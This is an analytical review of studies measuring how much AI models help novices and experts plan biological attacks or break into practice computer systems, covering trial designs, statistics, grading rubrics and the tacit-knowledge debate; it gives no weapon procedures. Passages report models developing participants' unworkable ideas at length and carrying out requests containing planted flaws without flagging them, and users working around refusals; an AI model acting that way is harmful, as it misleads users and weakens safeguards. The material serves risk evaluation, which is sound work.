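Two early studies asked people to plan a biological attack on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared plans by 36 experts, students and novices. Some had only the internet, and others had one of two language models as well. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Plans written with a model still had major flaws. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

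OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, and gave those in the AI groups a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that the model helps experts more than students.

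GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, and neither result applies to current models. The two studies are still useful for learning about study design. One tested models with their refusals intact and the other tested a model that refused less, so even identical scores would have meant different things.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains so far. ("In silico" means on a computer.) It defines novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people without science backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written questions, each person alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked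 on two sets of longer coding projects, with each person in only one condition.

Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest project. The AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could check one model's answers against another's. The no-AI group even had to turn off the AI summaries in search results.

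Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy without models was about 5%, which gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, close to the "over 17%" that the researchers report. The novices with models therefore got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. If the 5% baseline is correct, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with models of about 12% to 27%.

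So the effect is large, and the novices with models were still wrong most of the time. The average also covers very different results.

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of three biology coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology project | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On another coding task, everyone scored zero, with or without models. The long virology project was the only one of the eight sets where models gave no advantage, and the difference between 58.2% and 53.4% could be due to chance. Both groups had received the key published paper at the start, so they didn't have to search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result. If they are right, much of the models' help on the other sets came from finding and condensing the relevant source, and someone who already has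 that source may gain much less. The project also had other problems, including a missing section in the participants' instructions that made three of the ten scoring criteria for one part unusable.

Experts had taken four of the task sets with internet access but no AI, and the novices with models beat them on three. The experts averaged 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31.0% on the human pathogen test. They outscored the novices in molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Extra time may therefore explain part of the novices' lead, and the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model can replace an expert in a project that needs judgement over months.

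Models working alone often did better than the people using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly double the novices' 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, it scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. Bean and colleagues found the same kind of gap with medical advice. Some of the gap comes from choosing the best model after the test, since a novice doesn't know in advance which one to trust. On the human pathogen test, which compares people with the average model, both scored about 41%.

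People with models clearly outscored the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, by 27.8% to 21.1%. This result is shaky, since the set had just 18 questions. The researchers also stopped collecting data early because a few participants found some of the questions posted online in full.

Participants also reported how sure they were. When they said they were 100% confident, people with models scored about 45% on average and people without them scored about 35%. Full confidence was therefore a slightly better sign of a right answer for people with models, but they still missed more than half of the credit.

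### How far the novice result reaches

The most obvious weakness is the sample, because only ten people produced all the written answers. Each worked in both conditions, so differences in general ability don't bias the comparison much, but a sample this small can't show how the effect varies across a population. Some participants had evaluated language models or written prompts professionally, and would probably get more out of a model than most novices. Hourly pay with no bonus for right answers gave participants little reason to cheat, but it may also have given them little reason to keep trying when they worked without a model.

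*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects that the ratio distracts from the low accuracy behind it, and that most of the tasks were too harmless to provide much evidence about weapons. The second objection bears on one of the study's most alarming findings, that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. If the post is right that only the long virology project was likely to trigger safeguards, the other tasks did little to test them. When the researchers ran the four models on that project on their own, two refused most or all requests.

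A larger gap separates the tasks from any real project, since most were single questions with an answer key. The study shows that novices with 2025 models could answer specialist questions much better than novices with a search engine, and today's stronger models probably help at least as much. It doesn't show how many of those novices could combine the answers into a workable plan.

### Biologists writing plans

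Developers have tested planning more directly, usually with very few people. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's 2025 trials with novices showed notable uplift on one part of weapons planning. This result contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. More recent trials use trained scientists.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, describes one such test in unusual detail. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise to write a complete plan for a difficult but already published virology task. They had 16 hours spread over three days. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The model also wrote five plans by itself. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures,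 any one of which would make the plan fail.

Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. They were significantly better than the internet-only plans. The best still had two critical failures, and no participant produced a complete plan. The model's own five plans averaged 4.0, so the biologists did not measurably improve on what it could do alone. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

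The groups are small enough that odd results can appear. In an earlier trial, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people with its successor. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, or it may be chance.

Secondhand accounts of this trial give average scores as a share of the available points. One reports 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports 0.27 for a control group and 0.68 for plans the model wrote by itself. Both accounts could be right, because the card describes two trials, each with its own control group. The counts of critical failures are more reliable and more informative than these scores. The average plan written with Mythos Preview earned nearly two thirds of the points but still contained about four errors, any one of which would have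 made it fail.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a large-scale attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also saw cases where a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it at length without flagging the problem. Separately, more than a dozen experts questioned the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, for help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

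Later cards describe stronger help but the same kinds of failure. In an exercise described in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, five teams of non-experts reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a plan. Such self-reports are weak evidence, as the programmers who misjudged AI's effect on their speed showed. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. The model often noticed scientific flaws that testers had planted in a request, but carried out the request anyway.

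Another exercise with Mythos 5 had a beneficial aim related to plant disease. Teams of general biologists did better overall than teams of specialists in the subject, and expert graders judged that two people had produced 40 to 95 working days' worth of output in two days. This is the best sign yet that a model can substitute for rare expertise on some tasks. But the exercise compared generalists with specialists, so it can't by itself show how much of the generalists' success came from the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the company's threshold for help with novel weapons but had not crossed it, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor judgement about which plans would work.

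An outside assessment of the next version, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed that threshold. But it criticized how much the conclusion depended on the subjective opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemistry. It also objected that no third party had checked the biological and chemical findings. OpenAI has used outside testers for at least some models. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the nonprofit's scientists ran benchmarks and also questioned the model about sensitive biology. The model outscored every expert on each of the four knowledge benchmarks. Expert questioning is quicker than a trial, but it can only produce an opinion about uplift because measuring uplift requires a comparison group.

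### Attacking practice computer systems

Cybersecurity trials can avoid much of this reliance on opinion, because a practice system records whether someone broke in. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial, which Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three chains of challenges covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

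The uplift in completing a whole chain was mostly not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so a moderate benefit could not have been detected on them. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds.

An 18-point gain would matter in practice, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group had 30 novices and completion rose from 12% to 30%. The margin of error would be about 20 points in either direction, so the data would be consistent with anything from no effect to a gain of nearly 40 points.

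AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as an "onboarding" effect, in which AI gives people enough basic skill or motivation to get started but helps less with the later steps. If that holds up, AI may increase the number of people who attempt an attack more than it increases each person's chance of finishing one. A test that scored only complete successes would not have shown this pattern, which is a good reason to record progress at every step.

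Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. Both are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed, and the people who succeed with AI may differ from those who succeed without it.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. Its models are also a year or more behind current ones. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, describes how Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The trial's weak results are no reassurance about what a novice could do with a late-2026 model.

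### Scoring a plan that reads well and fails

Outside cybersecurity, somebody usually has to read a plan and judge it. A fluent but wrong plan, which reads like expert work but contains at least one error that would make it fail, is hard to score because it is good in several respects. Graders can avoid much of the confusion by scoring four qualities separately:

- Willingness is whether the model gave an answer at all.
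- Plausibility is whether the answer would convince a reader who did not check it.
- Correctness is whether its statements are true and its steps work.
- Completeness is whether it covers everything that the project requires.

Suppose two people each write a plan for building a bicycle wheel, and a grader scores both plans out of ten. Plan A, written with an AI model, is polished and covers every stage, but its spokes are the wrong length to fit the rim. Plan B, written with a search engine, is clumsy, leaves out some useful advice and contains several small mistakes, none of which would stop the wheel from turning.

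| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | 10 | 10 |
| Plausibility | 9 | 5 |
| Correctness (share of statements that are right) | 9 | 8 |
| Completeness | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Fatal errors | 1 | 0 |
| Would the wheel work? | No | Yes |

Plan A has the higher average score, even though it fails and plan B works. It also scores higher on correctness, because the wrong spoke length is only one mistake among many true statements. If 100 people with models wrote plans like A and 100 people without them wrote plans like B, a study that reported the average would find an uplift of two points, although the model had reduced success from 100% to zero. Plans like A fail because, under the product rule, one impossible step makes the whole project impossible.

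A better rubric has gates, which are requirements a plan must meet regardless of its other scores. The 18 critical failures in the Mythos Preview trial work this way. An assessor can then report both the share of plans that pass every gate and the average score, which can still show progress among plans that all fail.

Counting the failed gates gives a rough idea of how far away success is. *Claude Mythos* estimates that if plans average four critical failures, about 2% should have none. The estimate assumes that failures occur at random, in which case the share of plans with none is e^−4, or 1.8%. By the same formula, cutting the average by about a third, from 6.6 failures to 4.3, would raise the share of flawless plans tenfold, from 0.14% to 1.4%.

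But failures may not be random. If they had been random in the Mythos Preview group, four or five of the 12 plans should have had three failures or fewer. Anthropic reports that only two did, and that the model's own plans all had between three and five. With so few plans, this could be chance. It could also mean that nearly everyone made some of the same mistakes, perhaps because the model made them. In that case, the share of flawless plans would stay at zero until a model stopped making those mistakes, and could then rise abruptly.

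Gates are reliable only if the graders' list of requirements is right for every plan, but a participant may have found a different route to which one of the requirements doesn't apply.

Rubrics that reward completeness also tend to reward length. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, while Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. The newer model wrote shorter answers and skipped small sub-steps that earned points. Anthropic did not consider this a real loss of ability, which seems right. An expert can fill in the routine parts of a short, correct plan, but a novice may not be able to, so how much detail a plan needs depends on who will use it.

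A different error is to count as harmful every answer that people obtain despite a model's safeguards. This overstates uplift because such answers have often been less accurate than the model's ordinary ones. Most of the evidence comes from older models, and it is unclear whether this still holds for the models of 2026, since a stronger model may lose less accuracy or none. Graders should therefore check these answers for correctness like any others. Trials that use a version without safeguards, as Anthropic's did, avoid the problem, but they measure what the model could contribute without safeguards, not with them.

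### Graders who don't know the field

These tests require a grader who can recognize a fatal error. Few people can do that in a rare specialty, and fluent answers make errors harder to spot. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped users most in the fields they knew least about. One of them warned that this impression might arise partly because mistakes are hard to spot outside one's own field.

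When graders miss errors, a study can show uplift that does not exist. Suppose every plan in a study contains one fatal error, so none would work. Graders catch the error in 80% of the clumsy plans that people wrote without a model, but in only 50% of the polished plans that people wrote with one. They will then pass 20% of the first group and 50% of the second, and the model will seem to have made success two and a half times as likely.

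Hiding the groups from the graders doesn't fully solve this, because graders can sometimes infer the group from the writing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out in lists of steps. Someone could rewrite all the plans in the same plain style before grading, but the rewriter could introduce or remove errors.

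Weak grading also becomes a bigger problem as plans improve. If misses are independent, a grader who misses half of all fatal errors will pass a plan with four of them only about 6% of the time, but will pass a plan with a single fatal error half of the time. Mediocre graders therefore have the most trouble distinguishing plans with one fatal error from plans with none, which is the distinction that matters most to an assessor.

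Graders can make the opposite mistake and reject a good answer because it differs from what they expect. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it built a set of bioinformatics questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, up to five experts tried each question, and none of them could solve 23 of the questions. Anthropic could not tell whether those 23 were impossible or extremely hard, and it removed another four because of flawed wording. If no available expert can solve a problem and the model's answer differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong.

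AI graders are cheap and aren't affected by fatigue, but they may have the same gaps as the model they grade. If a plan relies on a false claim that the grader also treats as true, the grader will confidently pass it. A panel of AI graders helps less than its size suggests, as the nine AI judges described earlier showed.

The most useful check is to measure the graders' accuracy. Researchers can give graders a mix of sound plans and plans with planted errors, then record how often each grader catches the errors and how often each rejects a sound plan. Murray and colleagues did something similar when they gave a reviewer falsified probabilities. With harmless subjects, researchers can also carry out a sample of the plans, for instance by building the wheel. Nobody should do that for weapons, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not directly assess whether the biological designs from its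 tests would work. A grader's verdict on such a plan is therefore a prediction, and reporting the grader's error rate helps readers judge it.

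## Testing novices in a real laboratory

In a laboratory trial, researchers can measure what people actually make instead of guessing whether a plan would work. Between June and August 2025, Active Site ran the largest such trial of AI uplift so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in core task completion between people using leading AI models and people using only the internet. But nearly everyone in both groups failed, and the models seemed to help with some tasks much more than others.

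### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. To count as novices, they could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, though about half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks without a teacher.

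There were five tasks: a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid, a cell culture task, an assembly task that needed specialist analysis, a production task and a measurement task. Cell culture, assembly and production formed the core sequence. The tasks model skills that virology requires, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that they would not combine into anything dangerous.

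Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no procedure. They had to work out what to do, which equipment to use and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from then checked it against a pass mark. (The researchers lowered the pass mark for production after the trial, to match what their own staff could achieve, but they did so before learning who had been in which group.)

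This design avoids several problems of computer-based studies. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results, and told both groups not to study for the tasks between sessions. Four people in the internet group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to catch dangerous requests.

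### Too few people finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a large reduction in success, no effect, or more than a doubling. One more success in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

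Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them, and they recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Its chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%, was 73%.

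The trial does provide good evidence against a very large effect. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to about 7 points better. The gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted both lie far outside it. Mid-2025 models evidently did not enable the average novice to finish this work in eight weeks, but they may have helped moderately.

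### Uneven help across the tasks

The models also helped with different tasks from the ones the researchers had expected when they planned the study.

| Core task | Assumed: internet only | Assumed: with models | Observed: internet only | Observed: with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembly | 59% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

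They had assumed that models would add 5 percentage points in cell culture and 27 in assembly. Instead, the group with models did about 14 points better in cell culture and 3 points worse in assembly. That group also did slightly better on the warm-up (82% against 78%) and the measurement task (10% against 7%).

Cell culture provides the best evidence of real uplift on a whole task. Success rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25 that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This evidence is still not conclusive, because the researchers tested only for a benefit from models, which makes a significant result easier to reach, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. If models had no effect on any of four tasks and the tests were independent, at least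 one test would be significant about 19% of the time.

People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among participants who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with models and four without. These results partly reflect successes already counted, but finishing sooner would matter to anyone whose next task depended on the cells.

To get more information from such small numbers, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so data from tasks with many successes help estimate the effect on tasks with few. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the statistical model). They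 put the probability that AI models help at all at about 86%.

The figure of 1.42 applies to a single typical task. For the core sequence, the same method gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the observed 0.79 because the method gives little weight to nine successes and relies more on the other results. That is reasonable if the tasks are alike, but cell culture and assembly may differ too much for results from one to help much in estimating the other. The researchers also added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

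Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by splitting the four main tasks into 22 steps. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the group with models for 21 of the 22, the exception being the last step of the assembly task. (An earlier summary by Active Site divides the work differently and counts 16 of 17.) These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. When the researchers analyzed each task as a whole, they found an 81–96% probability that models helped people get further.

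Some early steps also required very little. For the first, people only had to report that they had started. People with models started more tasks, which resembles the "onboarding" effect that Aguirre and colleagues found in cybersecurity.

### Good instructions but unreliable analysis

The participants' conversations with the models help explain the uneven results. For routine procedures such as cell culture, people got usable step-by-step instructions. In the assembly task, they needed the model to analyze specialist data and recommend particular materials, and it often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

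Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. This suggests that novices can learn from experience to distrust a model's fluent answers, though general distrust doesn't enable them to identify which answers are wrong.

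Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how a technique should look, which is hard to put into words. Models can interpret pictures, but 40% of the people with access to a model never uploaded a picture.

The trial provides little evidence that participants would have done better if they had used the models more. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to examine, neither the amount of text exchanged with models nor the number of uploaded pictures predicted success. But the estimates were imprecise, and people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict success, but there was no sign that models helped high and low scorers differently.

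### Recounting the failures

In the assembly task, 60 people in the group with models requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. At first, it seemed that nearly everyone who requested materials had the right information and that most then failed because they lacked manual skill.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, showed that this was wrong in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations, and found that many people whom the original analysis counted as correct had requested several components, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

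| Stage of the assembly task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People with models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. The original count implied that four of them had failed by choosing the wrong components or method and 44 at the laboratory bench. In the recount, 31 had chosen wrongly and 17 had made workable choices but still failed. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), not the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

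This matters in practice because people can choose components and a method for this task entirely on a computer. Better text from a model may do little to improve poor manual skills, but a more accurate model could improve these choices directly. As a rough illustration, if all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes (32% of the whole group) instead of 12.

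That calculation is probably optimistic. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. If their hands-on success rate were half as high, the total would be about 18. The 41% is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%. The calculation could also be too low, because someone who reached the right choice only near the end of the trial had little time left to carry it out and would count as a hands-on failure.

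The recount classifies participants' choices, not the advice that led to them. A participant could choose wrongly by ignoring good advice, or by asking a question that left out something the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found in the conversations that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so model errors explain a good part of the 31 wrong choices, but not necessarily all of them.

The recount also can't give a new estimate of uplift, because it covers only the group with models. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at assembly. If 29 of them had made workable choices, the group's hands-on success rate would be 48%, and the models would have made almost no difference to people's choices. If only 20 had, the rate would be 70%, which would suggest that models helped people choose but that those people then did worse at the hands-on work. Nobody has published a recount of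 the internet group that would show which case is closer to the truth. Either way, the overall result is still 12 successes with models and 14 without.

However, the recount weakens one of the original comparisons. Hong and colleagues had found that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but requests turned out to be a poor measure of what people later used. One of the 22 steps has the same problem, since a long list of requests would have been more likely to include the right items.

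Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made. They also found that the older models were much worse at handling poorly worded questions. The second finding may matter more for novices, because a model that can handle a bad question would narrow the gap that Bean and colleagues found between the information models contain and what users get from them.

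From these two findings, Rodriguez and colleagues infer that future trials could find greater uplift. The inference is sound for the assembly task, but the evidence concerns the quality of models' advice, not what people achieved with it. A novice with perfect advice would still have to do the bench work, at which 17 of the 29 people with workable choices failed.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, found a similar mixture of help and confusion. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Each person tried to complete a common three-day procedure with harmless materials,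 and could try again if the first attempt failed.

| Result | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The model's group did better on each measure, but with ten people this means very little. Even if the model had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in that group's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped people in both groups when they got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small to yield statistically significant results.

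The observations of how people used AI may be more valuable than the counts. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confused the novices considerably, even though the error is obvious to anyone looking at the machine. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. Volunteers also found the speaking version distracting and mostly used its written instructions instead, although a system that can watch someone work might seem better suited to teaching a manual skill.

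Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much, and should instead record in detail how people use the models. Their case for detailed records is strong, since nobody could have corrected the larger trial's assembly count without the notebooks. But giving up on significance goes too far. The larger trial's most useful result is that a very large effect is unlikely, and observation could not have shown this without a comparison group and a reasonable number of people.

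They also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the one before. In the larger trial, participants who chose the wrong components could not show whether they could have done the hands-on part. Separate segments would have let researchers measure both abilities in everyone.

Neither trial tested a model from 2026. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out while the larger trial was running. One of them, GPT-5, became available to participants only 15 days before the trial ended. No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

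### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some commentators took the larger trial as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge still protects against misuse by novices. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, compares the trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which models made novices several times as accurate on written biology questions. It concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. On this view, a person still needs steady hands, familiarity with equipment and the ability to notice when something looks wrong, which are hard to learn from text. Participants' preference for YouTube fits this view. Romero-Severson and colleagues also write that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person, though their pilot was too small to test this.

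SecureBio disagrees in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean several kinds of know-how that are not equally hard to acquire. Some is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. Some is muscle memory, and some exists only in a team whose members have learned to work together. By the paper's estimate, a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure in order and recognize common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years.

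Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest routes to causing harm need only the routine skills, and that treating all tacit knowledge as one barrier therefore overstates the protection it provides. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including some in high school, take part in a synthetic biology competition each year.

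Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers, colleagues and years of practice. The estimates of learning times come from SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, not from an experiment. Active Site's trial is a better test because its novices had no teacher, and its results give each side some support.

More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which supports SecureBio's case because Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult, as people usually learn it from a mentor. Half of that group had succeeded after about 45 days, which fits the estimate of weeks to months. The recount of the assembly task also supports SecureBio's case, since many of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill were due to wrong choices on paper.

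In the sceptics' favour, only about 6% of all participants completed the core sequence, and most people who made workable choices in the assembly task still failed. A real project would also be harder. Participants didn't have to obtain materials from outside, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and some of the tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

The eight-week limit makes these results hard to interpret. Only people who had kept their cells alive could attempt the production task, so someone who took six weeks to learn cell culture had little time left for it. With a longer trial, more people in both groups would probably have finished, and a determined attacker might have much longer than eight weeks. But the completion rate would also be low if the later tasks needed judgement that these novices did not have, and the trial can't separate the two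 explanations.

Recent tests of models working alone suggest that expert judgement is still a weakness. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory reasoning, found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when they needed tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best. This finding is suggestive at most, because it came from an informal reading of the models' failures.

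*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested a related skill with 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. A model saw the evidence available at the time and had to decide what to do next, and the researchers graded its answer against the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria. Models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so some of these errors may resemble recall failures. The scores may also be a little too low, because a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one.

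Neither benchmark settles the dispute over whether someone could cause harm without judgement, because Jia and colleagues already grant that judgement is hard. Trials with harmless tasks can't answer that question directly either, but they can show how much a novice can do with routine skills. So far, novices in these trials have completed individual tasks fairly often but have rarely completed a whole sequence.

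*From Protocol to Pipette* raises the possibility that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the manual difficulties that the trials measured and make design errors matter more. Neither trial tested this arrangement.

Laboratory automation is improving. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and operate the equipment. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the tacit knowledge their users need. But people built and supplied this one, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results, so it still relied on expertise even when the person making a request had none. Its demonstrations covered a narrow range of work and did not test whether a novice could use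 it for anything dangerous.

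## Whether plans that fail can still do harm

In the laboratory trials, people who failed lost some time and harmless materials. Someone who fails to build a weapon may injure themselves or their neighbours, or learn enough to do better next time. A flawed plan can also be more dangerous than no plan, because someone may act on it.

A fluent but wrong plan might still do harm. It could persuade someone to make an attempt he would otherwise not have made, and he might have an accident while following it. The attempt might also partly succeed and hurt some people, though fewer than he intended. Even if nobody is hurt, the discovery of a failed weapon can force the evacuation of a street, fill a hospital with frightened people and take investigators away from other work.

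The same plan might also prevent harm. An attacker who spends a year on a project that can't work has a year less to spend on one that could, including a simpler attack that needs no special knowledge. Repeated failure may discourage him. Every purchase, test and conversation is another chance for somebody to notice what he is doing.

### Adding up the harm

A simple formula puts these effects together:

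expected harm = N[pHs + (1 − p)Hf]

N is the number of attempts in some period, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Hs is the average harm from a success and Hf is the average harm from a failure, both in the same units. The part in square brackets is the expected harm from one attempt.

In the invented figures below, Hs is 100 and Hf is 2.

| Situation | Attempts (N) | Chance of success (p) | Harm from successes | Harm from failures | Total |
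|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better plans | 10 | 0.05 | 50 | 19 | 69 |
| Worse plans, more attempts | 15 | 0.03 | 45 | 29 | 74 |
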